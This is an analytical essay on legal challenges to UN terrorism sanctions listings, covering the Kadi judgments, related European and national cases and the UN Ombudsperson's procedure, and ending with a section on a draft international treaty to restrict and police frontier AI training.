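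Youssef later returned to the Supreme Court to challenge Britain's conduct in the Sanctions Committee. Britain had initially blocked his listing but dropped its objection in 2005. He argued that the Foreign Secretary should have made sure beforehand that other governments' evidence against him did not come from torture. In 2016 the court ruled against him, holding that the minister could rely on his own assessment of untainted material and did not have to investigate what the other members had relied on. Judges may therefore review a government's domestic measures closely but give little scrutiny to its conduct on the committee, where the listing happens.

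### Reading the resolution so that no conflict arises

A judge can also find no conflict between the UN order and the right. The Federal Court of Canada did this in June 2009 in the case of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen who had travelled to Sudan in 2003 to visit his sick mother. Sudan detained him twice without charge. The Sanctions Committee listed him in July 2006, and from April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum because his passport had expired and he feared another arrest. Canada said it would give him a travel document if he had a paid ticket. Supporters bought him one, at the risk of prosecution for helping a listed person, but the government refused the document on the day of the flight.

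Citizens have a constitutional right to enter Canada. The government argued that the UN travel ban prevented Abdelrazik's return because he would have to pass through other countries. Justice Russel Zinn noted that the resolution did not require any state to refuse entry to its own nationals. He held that flying over a country was not transit through its territory, since otherwise the exception for nationals would be useless to anyone stranded abroad. The resolution also exempted travel needed for a judicial process, and Zinn ordered Abdelrazik to appear in court after landing. Zinn called the 1267 regime "a denial of basic legal remedies", but he did not need to disobey it to order Abdelrazik's return. Abdelrazik was home before the end of the month, but his assets remained frozen until the UN delisted him in November 2011.

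The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention and is not an EU court, turned this technique into a rule. In 2011 it decided the case of Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British forces in Iraq had held without charge for more than three years under a Security Council mandate. The judges presumed that the Security Council does not intend to make states violate human rights. Only clear and explicit language can displace that presumption, so a court must read an ambiguous resolution in the way that best fits those rights.

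In *Nada v Switzerland* (2012), the Security Council's language was clear. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded on land by Switzerland. The Sanctions Committee listed him in November 2001. Because Switzerland enforced the travel ban, he could not leave the enclave for at least six years, even to reach the rest of Italy. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in May 2005 for lack of evidence. The Swiss Federal Court nonetheless dismissed his case in 2007 because it considered itself bound by the resolutions unless they broke *jus cogens*, the higher rules that the EU's lower court had also used in 2005.

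The Strasbourg judges accepted that the resolution expressly required a travel ban, so they could not presume that the Security Council had intended otherwise. But they found that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not used it. Switzerland had not adapted the ban to Nada's age, his health or the fact that he lived in an enclave, and it had told the Sanctions Committee about the closed investigation only in September 2009, more than four years late. This violated his right to private and family life. He also had no effective remedy, because the Swiss courts had refused to examine his complaint on the merits. Because Switzerland could have done more within the resolution, the judges said they did not have to decide whether the Charter outranked the Convention. Nada had been off the UN list for three years by the time of the ruling, so it did not put Switzerland in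 breach of any order still in force against him.

*Al-Dulimi v Switzerland* (2016) extended the method furthest. The applicants were an Iraqi whom the UN identified as the former head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, and a Panamanian company he managed. A 2003 resolution required states to freeze the assets of senior figures in Hussein's government and transfer them immediately to a development fund for Iraq. Switzerland ordered confiscation in 2006, and the Swiss courts again declined to examine whether the listing was justified.

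Fifteen of the seventeen Strasbourg judges found a violation of the right to a fair hearing. The resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review a listing, so they read it as allowing enough review to prevent arbitrariness. A national court must be able to obtain evidence, confidentially if necessary, and must satisfy itself that the listing is not arbitrary. This is a lower standard than the "sufficiently solid factual basis" required by the 2013 Kadi judgment. Judge Angelika Nussberger dissented, arguing that the Security Council had told states to transfer the money without delay and that no fair reading of those words allowed a lawsuit first. Her objection has some force, because if a resolution's silence always permits review, a court can avoid every conflict that the Security Council has not expressly foreseen, and it never has to explain why a right should prevail over a conflicting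 order.

### Deferring, in Switzerland and the United States

The Swiss Federal Court reasoned much as the EU's lower court had in 2005, and deferred to the Security Council in both Nada's case and Al-Dulimi's. Kadi won a ruling against the freeze of his assets in Turkey, but an appeals board of the country's highest administrative court reversed it in 2007.

Kadi lost in the United States, where the judge deferred to the executive. The American freeze rested on the president's emergency powers and did not depend on any UN listing. In *Kadi v Geithner*, decided in March 2012, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington asked whether the Treasury had acted arbitrarily given the record before it. American law let the Treasury rely on hearsay and submit classified evidence that Kadi never saw. Bates found enough in the record to support the designation and rejected Kadi's constitutional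 claims.

Sixteen months later, the European judges found every allegation they examined unproved. Bates had a secret file and the Commission had only the UN's summary, so the two outcomes do not strictly contradict each other. They show that the result depends heavily on the standard of review and on who will hand over evidence. The United States, which had accused Kadi first, kept him on its Treasury list until November 2014, two years after the UN had removed him.

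### Aisha Qadhafi and an actual gap in UN sanctions

European judges mostly avoided the conflict with UN sanctions that they were said to have caused until 2023, when Aisha Qadhafi's case ended differently. In the earlier cases, Kadi's assets stayed frozen until the UN delisted him, Nada was already off the list, and another freeze replaced the one in *Ahmed*.

The Security Council listed Aisha Qadhafi in February 2011, during the uprising against her father, the Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi. The UN Security Council's *Aisha Muammar Muhammed Abu Minyar Qadhafi* (2014) gives the reason as "Daughter of Muammar Qadhafi" and also mentions her closeness to the regime and a breach of the travel ban. The EU copied the listing. She left Libya that August and later settled in Oman on condition that she stay out of politics.

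She won a first case in March 2017 because the EU Council had not given her its actual and specific reasons for keeping her on the list. The Council had renewed the listing a week before that judgment but told her only two years later. She sued again, and this time the Council relied on public statements from 2011 and 2013 in which she had called for the overthrow of Libya's new authorities and for revenge for her father's death. The General Court found in 2021 that nobody had explained why those statements still made her a threat in 2017 and 2020. The Council appealed with France's support.

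In *Council v El-Qaddafi* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union again applied the 2013 Kadi test to a UN listing and dismissed the EU Council's appeal. An authority may keep someone on a list if the original reason still holds, but when years have passed and the person's situation has changed, it may need an up-to-date assessment and more recent facts. The Council had argued that a letter from the Omani government proved El-Qaddafi was still dangerous, since Oman had made her promise to avoid politics. The judges noted that the Omani government had also written in that letter that she had kept the promise. They held that the Council had to justify keeping her on the list, rather than ask for evidence to justify removing her.

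The EU Council then asked the Court to keep her listing in force for three months, as had happened in Kadi's case in 2008. The Court refused because the Council had merely asserted that she might move her money, and because the listing was flawed in substance, which better paperwork would not fix.

On 16 October 2023 the UN's Libya committee lifted her travel ban but kept the asset freeze (United Nations, 2023). She had applied through the Focal Point with the Libyan government's support. On 9 November the Council of the European Union (2023) deleted her name from both of its lists. The Security Council still required every state to freeze her assets, but the EU no longer did so on its members' behalf. Member states therefore face the contradictory duties that the Kadi judgments had left unresolved, though the practical effect may be small because she lives outside Europe. Biersteker and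 van den Herik, writing in 2026, still describe the UN freeze as in place. Hers is the latest ruling in their list of concluded challenges, which runs to 2023.

### Did the Court cut Europe off from international law?

Critics of the 2008 Kadi judgment objected more to its reasoning than to its result. Lawyers call the reasoning dualist because it treats EU law and international law as separate systems, each with its own highest rules. Gráinne de Búrca, a scholar of EU law, argued in a 2010 article that the Court had abandoned its tradition of fidelity to international law. She thought it should have drawn on international law's own protection of human rights, and she worried about the example it set for courts elsewhere. If Europe's judges may put their constitution above the Security Council, so may judges in Moscow or Beijing, whose constitutions may protect different things. The German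 lawyer Bardo Fassbender placed the judgment in a tradition of nationalism.

The Australian lawyer Lorraine Finlay made a more practical objection in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2010). She argued that, on balance, national and regional courts should not review binding Security Council resolutions. Like the governments that opposed Kadi, she feared uneven enforcement. She thought the Kadi judgment had put EU governments in direct conflict with the UN Charter, and that wider review by courts would weaken the Council's ability to keep the peace. She did not defend the original listing procedure, and she credited the Council with real, if recent, improvements.

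The record partly supports Finlay. Aisha Qadhafi's case shows that the conflict can happen, but it took fifteen years to appear and involved someone the EU could link only to old speeches. Biersteker and van den Herik draw the opposite lesson about uniformity, arguing that sanctions will fragment as long as regional and national courts have to supply the due process that the UN does not. On that view, the remedy should come from the UN, and a court that simply defers to the UN removes the pressure to provide it.

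De Búrca's worry about other courts is harder to dismiss by counting cases. A court that disobeys the Security Council can answer it only if it acts on a principle it would accept from every other court. "We will examine this measure unless someone independent has already done so" meets that test, unlike "our constitution comes first", because courts in any country could adopt it without making the Council's orders optional, and because the Council can satisfy it. The two sides disagree about whether the Court of Justice ever adopted that principle.

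### "As long as"

The principle comes from an earlier dispute over whether the EU's own courts protected basic rights well enough. In 1974 a German company asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to test a European trade rule against the basic rights in the German constitution. The court agreed to do so as long as the European Community lacked comparable protection of its own. Lawyers call the decision *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". Twelve years later, in *Solange II*, the same court found that the European Court of Justice had developed that protection, and it stopped reviewing European measures for as long as the standard held.

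Strasbourg adopted the idea in 2005, in *Bosphorus v Ireland*. Ireland had impounded a Turkish airline's leased aircraft under an EU regulation, which itself carried out UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The judges laid down what is now the doctrine of equivalent protection:

- The international organisation must protect fundamental rights, in substance and through its procedures, in a way at least comparable to the Convention. The protection need not be identical.
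- If it does, and a state only carries out obligations that leave it no discretion, the court presumes that the state has respected the Convention.
- The applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection was manifestly deficient in the particular case.

The EU passed the *Bosphorus* test, but the European Court of Human Rights had more difficulty with the UN. In 2007 it declined to review the conduct of international forces in Kosovo acting under a Security Council mandate, and it did not make this restraint depend on how well the UN protected rights. In 2013, in the first round of Al-Dulimi's case, a smaller panel of judges applied the test to UN listings and found that the UN did not meet it. The larger panel that decided the case in 2016 said it did not have to decide whether the test applied, because it had found no conflict of obligations.

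Kokott and Sobotta (2012), in *The Kadi Case*, make the fullest argument that the Court of Justice had a *Solange* rule in mind. Juliane Kokott was an advocate general at the Court and Christoph Sobotta worked in her chambers, so they knew the institution well but were hardly neutral about it. They start from the Commission's argument in 2008 that judges should not intervene because Kadi could ask the UN to re-examine his case. A strictly dualist court, they reason, would have replied that UN procedures were irrelevant. The judges instead examined the procedure at some length and found no judicial protection in "that re-examination procedure", which implies that a better one might have changed the answer.

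This reads a good deal into one phrase. Courts often reject a fallback argument on its facts without accepting its premise, and de Búrca is among those who read the passage as leaving no such opening. Kokott and Sobotta also argue, without relying on the wording, that a single refusal by the Court threatened uniformity less than unconditional deference to the Security Council might have. If the Court had deferred, national constitutional courts might have taken back the job of protecting rights, as Germany's had in 1974, and each member state could then have disobeyed both the UN and the EU.

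Kokott and Sobotta also suggested that the EU courts could reduce clashes by waiting to hear a case until the listed person had tried the Ombudsperson, much as international tribunals expect complainants to use the remedies of their own country first. Weak cases would end at the UN, and judges would receive a fuller file in the others. They conceded that the EU treaties guarantee a right to sue, so even legislation might not be able to impose this condition.

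### What the 2013 judgment left of the idea

The Court of Justice's final Kadi judgment did not settle the dispute, because it partly supports both readings. The court examined the UN's procedure again, which suggests that it did not regard the matter as closed, but it found the procedure inadequate, citing the Strasbourg court's ruling in *Nada*.

But the judges also said that effective protection means a listed person must be able to get a court to declare the listing unlawful and annul it retroactively. The Ombudsperson could not declare that a listing had been wrong from the start, and good practice could not give such an office the power the Court described. The judges called review "all the more" necessary because the UN fell short, which suggests that they might have found it necessary anyway.

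The European judges did not defer on the facts either. Advocate General Bot had proposed a lighter review for listings that came from the UN. European Sanctions' commentary *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) notes that the Court rejected his proposal and suggests that it may have examined the UN's grounds more deeply than the General Court had. That weakens the claim that European judges leave the Security Council's decisions alone. When the EU authority has only the UN's reasons, a judge who tests those reasons is testing the UN listing itself, even if the judgment formally annuls only the EU measure.

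Courts can therefore still defer in principle, but only to something close to an international court with power to annul. That is considerably more than the "comparable" protection required by *Bosphorus*, and the critics have the stronger argument on this point. A rule meant to reward improvement gives the Security Council little reason to improve if only a full court is enough. Judges in some countries have been more flexible. Biersteker and van den Herik report that some courts have declined to hear a listed person who has not yet gone to the Ombudsperson, which is close to what Kokott and Sobotta proposed.

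## How does the UN Ombudsperson work, and is it enough?

The Security Council took eleven years from its first 1267 listings to build the present procedure for removing names. From 2002, listed people could apply for removal only through their own governments, until Resolution 1730 created the Focal Point in December 2006. Biersteker and van den Herik note that its staff forwarded requests to the Sanctions Committee without assessing their merits, checking only whether repeat requests contained new information.

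Resolution 1904 of December 2009 created the Ombudsperson for the 1267 list only. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010, when the list held some 500 names, according to Reinl's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list*. Prost could question governments and interview the petitioner, neither of which the Focal Point could do. But the resolution asked her only to present the main arguments to the committee, and removing a name still required every member's agreement.

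In June 2011 the Council, acting partly on the Ombudsperson's proposals, told her to make recommendations and adopted reverse consensus, under which a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless all fifteen committee members agree to reject it. Previously, one government could keep a person on the list against the wishes of the other fourteen.

### How much did Kadi have to do with it?

Pressure for reform began well before Kadi won in court. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for fair and clear procedures in 2004, and a UN summit repeated the call in September 2005, the same month Kadi lost his first case. The Group of Like-Minded States on Targeted Sanctions, which is mostly European and now has thirteen members, has lobbied the Council since 2005. Kadi's appeal was still pending when the Council opened the Focal Point in December 2006, so diplomats deserve most of the credit for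 that step.

The Ombudsperson owes much to the courts. The Council created the office fifteen months after the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi. Biersteker and van den Herik describe a fear at the time that European states would stop enforcing binding resolutions and that the rest of the world would follow. Their account is supported by the Council's decision to limit the office to the 1267 list, which was the subject of eighteen of the nineteen lawsuits over UN listings that had ended by 2010. They also give other reasons for the limit. The 1267 list was the longest, and delistings under other regimes might have interfered with peace negotiations. Still, if governments had been concerned only about the unfairness of the procedure, they would have had less reason to exclude people who faced it on shorter lists.

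The Watson Institute's 2006 white paper had discussed an ombudsperson as one option for review, so the Council already had a design that did not come from the courts when the 2008 judgment put pressure on it to act. It is harder to tell whether the courts prompted the move to reverse consensus. That change came less than nine months after the General Court ruled for Kadi in 2010, but also just as the office's first mandate was ending and Prost was asking for changes.

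### From petition to decision

Any person or organisation on the 1267 list can petition the Ombudsperson directly. The office had accepted 112 petitions by March 2025, according to its half-yearly report to the Security Council (*Письмо Омбудсмена от 28 марта 2025 года на имя Председателя Совета Безопасности*, 2025, Russian text). Individuals acting alone had brought 104 of them, and petitioners had a lawyer in 64.

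The Ombudsperson passes the petition to the Sanctions Committee and then has four months to gather information, which can be extended by two. The Ombudsperson requests information from the governments that proposed the listing, the committee's members, the petitioner's countries of nationality and residence, and the UN's sanctions-monitoring experts. If none of the governments that proposed the listing objects to removal, the Ombudsperson may shorten this period.

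Two months of dialogue follow, which the Ombudsperson can also extend by two months. The Ombudsperson normally travels to meet the petitioner, puts the allegations to them and judges how credible their answers are. Some governments share sensitive material only in person, so the Ombudsperson often collects evidence on the same trip. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who took up the post in 2022, could not contact one petitioner directly for security reasons, so he spoke to a relative and to the lawyer who had filed the petition.

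The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report with a recommendation, waits for UN translators to put it into six languages, and presents it to the committee. Other governments that supplied information can attend the presentation and speak, but they leave before the committee deliberates.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, the listing continues unless a committee member asks for removal and all the others agree. In three cases between July 2024 and March 2025, the committee confirmed the listing on the day of the presentation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members decide to keep them.

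When the committee is divided over a removal, any member can have the chair refer the case to the full Security Council, which has sixty days to decide. The sanctions stay in force until it does. The same fifteen governments sit on both bodies, but the veto applies in the Council, so a permanent member might be able to block a removal despite reverse consensus. Biersteker and van den Herik report that neither the committee nor the Council has ever overturned a recommendation. The threat of a referral might still influence an Ombudsperson who wanted to avoid a confrontation, and outsiders could not detect this because the reports are confidential.

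A petition can take more than a year even when the Ombudsperson keeps to the time limits, as Yassine Chekkouri's case shows. According to the Office of the Ombudsperson's *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024), his petition went to the committee on 23 June 2023. Malanjum spent six months gathering information and four on the dialogue, the maximum allowed for each. He submitted his report on 23 April 2024 and presented it on 21 June. The committee removed Chekkouri from the list on 23 August, fourteen months after the process began, and he received a redacted copy of the report two weeks later.

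Petitioners have received a copy of the Ombudsperson's report since June 2024, when the Council renewed the mandate. Before that, they received only a summary. But the report still arrives after the decision, so a petitioner can learn from it why they lost and cannot use it to change the result without filing a new petition with new information.

### A reasonable and credible basis today

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing at the time of the review. This standard is well below the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and neither a conviction nor an acquittal by a criminal court decides the outcome. Malanjum explained that he examined the information behind a national judgment, considered it alongside the other information he had gathered, including the petitioner's account, and drew his own conclusions.

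Because the test concerns the present, someone who really did support Al-Qaida can be removed from the list by showing that they have broken with it. In February 2025, for instance, the committee removed Lionel Dumont, whom a French court had convicted over armed robberies committed by an Islamist gang in the 1990s. Removal does not clear the person of past wrongdoing, nor does it necessarily mean that the committee was wrong to list them.

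The same focus limits what a wrongly listed person can win. Malanjum wrote that he might well conclude that a person had never been linked to Al-Qaida or ISIL, since the committee had listed people without hearing from them. But he made no assumptions about what its members had known at the time, and he did not regard his analysis as a review of their decision.

A person whose assets are frozen can often do without a ruling on the original listing, because removal from the list unfreezes them. But if an enforcement body had already disabled a data centre, the operator would need someone to decide whether the body had good grounds when it acted, and the Ombudsperson does not rule on that kind of question.

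### What a 70% success rate can show

By March 2024 the committee had decided 100 cases, granting 70 requests and refusing 30, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). A year later the totals were 72 granted and 33 refused. The successful requests had taken 67 people and 28 organisations off the list.

The rate has fallen steeply, which the cumulative figure does not show. Comparing these totals with those in earlier reports (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2016, 2021) gives the results for each period.

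| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 12 | 81% |
| August 2016 to December 2021 | 26 | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| December 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The strongest cases may have come first. Later petitions may also include more repeat attempts by people the committee had already refused, or concern newer listings for which governments kept better files. A stricter Ombudsperson would produce the same pattern, and seventeen cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

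The record does at least show that in 72 cases an independent reviewer found no adequate basis for keeping a name on the list, and that the fifteen members, who had access to the full report, never unanimously rejected that finding. Many of those people would probably have stayed on the list under the old rule, which let any one government keep them there.

The 70% figure is probably too high an estimate of the share of all listings that lacked a basis, because a person with a good answer to the allegations has more reason to petition than one who is still fighting for ISIL. Between 2008 and 2010 the Sanctions Committee reviewed all 488 names on its list and removed 45, or about 9%. That estimate is probably too low, because the committee was judging its own work and needed unanimity to remove anyone. The share of listings without a sound basis may have been somewhere between the two, but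 that is a wide range.

Some people with good cases never apply. Malanjum suspected that many listed people did not know the office existed, which was partly why he gave talks in South-East Asia in 2024. Because the names of failed petitioners and all reports stay secret, researchers cannot compare people who applied with those who did not. They also cannot tell how many of the 72 successful petitioners were wrongly listed from the start and how many had changed their conduct.

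The number of names removed from the list does not measure the Ombudsperson's work either, because people also come off it by other routes. The Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025) records that the Security Council removed Syria's transitional president and his interior minister by resolution in November 2025. The Council did this to help Syria's economic recovery, and nobody had to petition the Ombudsperson.

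### Did the Ombudsperson end the lawsuits?

Biersteker and van den Herik count fifty legal challenges to UN listings that courts and similar bodies concluded between 2000 and 2023. Thirty-two concerned the 1267 list, and the last of those ended in June 2017. All thirteen that ended from 2018 on concerned other sanctions regimes, whose targets have no access to the Ombudsperson. The two scholars take this as a sign that the office works and that judges increasingly accept it as the proper place for complaints.

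The dates fit their inference better than they first appear to. Fourteen of the 1267 challenges ended after 2010, when the Ombudsperson was already at work, but most of these had begun earlier. EU case numbers include the year of filing, and only one 1267 lawsuit on the scholars' list was filed in the EU courts after 2011, when the Security Council adopted reverse consensus. Mohammed al-Ghabra, one of the men from the British *Ahmed* case, brought it in 2013.

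But the people on the list also changed. The businessmen and charities that the UN listed after September 2001 often had European bank accounts and could hope to gain from a lawsuit in Luxembourg. Many of them had left the list by 2017, and an ISIL commander in Syria was unlikely to sue. Petitions to the Ombudsperson fell too, when they should have kept coming if the office had simply taken over the courts' work. The office opened 70 cases in its first six years and 42 in the next eight and a half, and between April 2024 and March 2025 it accepted one. A good review procedure therefore cannot be the whole reason people now contest 1267 listings less often.

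The comparison with other regimes has a further weakness. Seven of the thirteen later lawsuits arose from sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. Some of these, including Bank Refah's and Bank Tejarat's, challenged measures that the EU had taken on its own initiative, so no UN reviewer could have dealt with them. The Ombudsperson probably explains part of the decline, most directly by getting people such as Kadi off the list, but the counts cannot show how much.

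### What the office lacks

The Ombudsperson cannot order the committee to do anything. Biersteker and van den Herik conclude that the office does not provide an effective remedy in law but has come to provide one in practice, because its recommendations have always prevailed. In 2013, however, the Court of Justice held that UN review still fell short. The unbroken record is good evidence of how governments behave in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a case that a permanent member considered vital, since no permanent member has yet pushed its opposition to a vote in the Council.

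The office cannot compel anyone to produce evidence either. In the two cases the committee decided between late March and late September 2024, seven governments did not respond to Malanjum. Governments that had proposed listings sometimes sent detailed information and sometimes only their opinion on whether the person should stay listed. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified material, plus one made for a particular case. When the governments behind a listing don't respond, that tends to help the petitioner, because Malanjum expected them to answer the petitioner's account with more than the published summary of reasons. But a government may also hold a document that would clear the petitioner, and the Ombudsperson has no way to find out.

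The Ombudsperson's terms of employment have long drawn complaints. The UN engages the Ombudsperson as a consultant, and in early 2025 the contract became less secure because the UN was short of cash and could not guarantee funding for long. The UN Secretariat administers the office. Malanjum acknowledged that it increasingly let him manage his own staff, but said he did not have full autonomy and that the structural problems remained. He also wrote that governments should not "attempt to influence or coax the Ombudsperson" towards a particular result. The office depends on the Security Council, whose decisions it reviews. Its mandate runs until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), and lapses unless the Council renews it.

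The shortage of money has already affected petitioners. In the winter of 2024–25 the Secretariat told Malanjum it had no funds for one of his trips. He had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and meetings with officials. The committee allowed him two extra months, the petitioner agreed, and the trip eventually took place. Malanjum did not think the delay had made the procedure unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent. Slow translation held up other cases before the committee could consider them.

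On 4 March 2025 Malanjum gave notice that he would resign on 1 October. He chose a long notice period so that the Secretariat could find a successor before he left. The office has no deputy, and the post stood empty for about eleven months after Catherine Marchi-Uhel left in 2017. A vacancy is especially damaging in this office because reverse consensus applies only to a recommendation, and nobody can make one while the post is empty.

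The secrecy of the reports is harder to judge. In September 2024 one government proposed publishing them in cases where the petitioner had succeeded. Publication would let future petitioners see how the Ombudsperson applies the test and let outsiders check whether similar cases get similar results. Malanjum saw the appeal but feared that governments would share less information if they expected publication, so he suggested releasing only redacted versions. His proposal would leave out the refusals, where someone remains under sanctions and the public has most reason to want an explanation.

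Banks and other businesses may hold a listing against a customer long after a successful petition has led the UN to delete it. Biersteker and van den Herik would like the UN to give people legal help at that stage too, which it does not do now.

### A stronger Focal Point, and nobody to run it

All of this applies only to the 1267 list. The other regimes, with 61% of UN listings in 2025, had only the Focal Point.

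Reformers tried for years to close the gap. *Fairly Clear Risks*, a 2018 United Nations University report, recommended separate review mechanisms for sanctions in armed conflicts and for those against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. When members of the Security Council discussed the idea informally in April 2022, several objected that it would create two classes of listed people, and most preferred to extend the Ombudsperson's remit to every list. The Council mentioned that possibility in its Haiti sanctions resolution of October 2022, but when it renewed those sanctions a year later, it referred only to the Focal Point.

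The compromise was Resolution 2744, which the Council adopted unanimously on 19 July 2024. It allowed the Focal Point, which had previously only forwarded petitions, to investigate them. The office now has up to four months to gather information from governments and UN experts, then two months to relay questions and answers between them and the petitioner. It then sends the committee a confidential report on the main arguments. The report cannot contain an explicit recommendation, and removal from the sanctions list still requires every committee member to agree.

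On paper, people on the other lists have roughly what people on the 1267 list had in 2010. They can get a hearing but no independent verdict, and one government can still keep a name on the list when the other fourteen want it removed. Biersteker and van den Herik suggest that the Focal Point could arrange its reports so that a reader can see which conclusion the evidence supports. That might sway an undecided member, but not one determined to keep the name on the list.

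One argument for treating the lists differently is that, in a civil war, the UN may offer to lift sanctions on a militia leader in return for a ceasefire. If a reviewer had already removed the leader for lack of evidence, the UN could no longer make that offer. The Council avoids setting precise criteria for delisting partly so that it does not hinder mediators. But this reasoning justifies keeping people on a list because they are useful in a negotiation, whether or not the allegations against them are true, and it does not help someone whom the UN has confused with somebody else. It also does not cleanly separate the regimes, since the Council delisted Syria's president from the 1267 list for diplomatic reasons even though that list has an Ombudsperson.

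Biersteker and van den Herik worry that the Focal Point, the weaker procedure, could become the norm. It serves fourteen regimes and the Ombudsperson serves only one, so governments might come to see the Ombudsperson as an anomaly and cut the office back. If the Council ended the 1267 regime, the office would end too.

So far the stronger Focal Point has mostly not been put into practice. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to appoint someone within three months (United Nations, 2024). He first had to consult a new working group of all fifteen Council members, which decides by consensus, according to *Sanctions* (2024) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. China wanted the appointment to require the members' consent. The deadline passed in October 2024. In an article accepted in January 2026, Biersteker and van den Herik still treated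 the post as vacant and blamed disagreements among the permanent members. Meanwhile, the new procedure had replaced the old one for every petition filed from the day of the vote (UN Security Council, 2024).

An appointment in the months that followed was unlikely because the Council could not agree on who should chair its committees. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces the deadlock to a dispute over sanctions on Iran. France, the United Kingdom and the United States held that UN sanctions had come back into force in 2025, while China and Russia denied this and refused to accept a chair for the Iran committee. Because members treat the chairs as a package, every sanctions committee and working group went without one. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported in August that the dispute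 was still unresolved.

Committee chairs normally handle delisting requests. In their absence, the Council's monthly presidents did only urgent work, generally including exemptions and new listings, according to Security Council Report. Some governments apparently thought that normal service would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute. The 1267 list still changed, and lost three entries on 24 October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a notice on a sanctions news site. Reverse consensus had made it hard for one government to defeat a recommendation, but it offered no protection against governments leaving posts unfilled.

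## What safeguards do proposals for policing covert AI projects contain?

As of December 2026, no international body has a mandate to find and disable covert AI projects, and governments have not yet concluded an agreement that such a project would violate. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

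So far, safeguards for the targets of AI enforcement exist only in researchers' proposals. In November Trump discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) sees the Dialogue as a forum where states could negotiate binding rules.

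### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their treaty would ban its development worldwide, possibly for decades, until it could proceed safely. They offer the text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes, so the omission of a safeguard may be unintentional.

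Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP, or floating-point operations). States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. The ban would have covered well-known models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

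Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years at full capacity to reach the limit.

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training methods and collect information. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General and could recall them, and each Council member could veto the body's decisions. Where delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research, so a lawful training run could become prohibited overnight. The change would last thirty days unless the Council extended it.

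### From suspicion to attack

Article X allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Any member state can request one based on credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Council must approve the request by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. After approval, the host government has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, other states may watch the site, and their officials may inspect people and vehicles as they leave.

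The host government has some protection. Both it and the government that asked for the visit must approve the inspectors, who may report only what bears on the treaty. A country faces at most twenty challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes that limit. The company that owns the site has no say in any of this.

Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of breaking the treaty notifies it and sends the complaint to the Council and the Director-General. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council may have the technical body compile documents, hold closed sessions and recommend solutions. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective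 Actions.

Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI development, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware. Any member state may take one if there is "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits or is about to start. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and other urgent cases, the state should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government.

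The acting state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, the activities and assets targeted, and the conditions on which it will stop. It can delay publication until security permits. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target has verifiably lost or surrendered its equipment, or when the acting state concludes that the threat is over. The Council reviews every action for necessity, proportionality and correct targeting, but Article XII sets no deadline.

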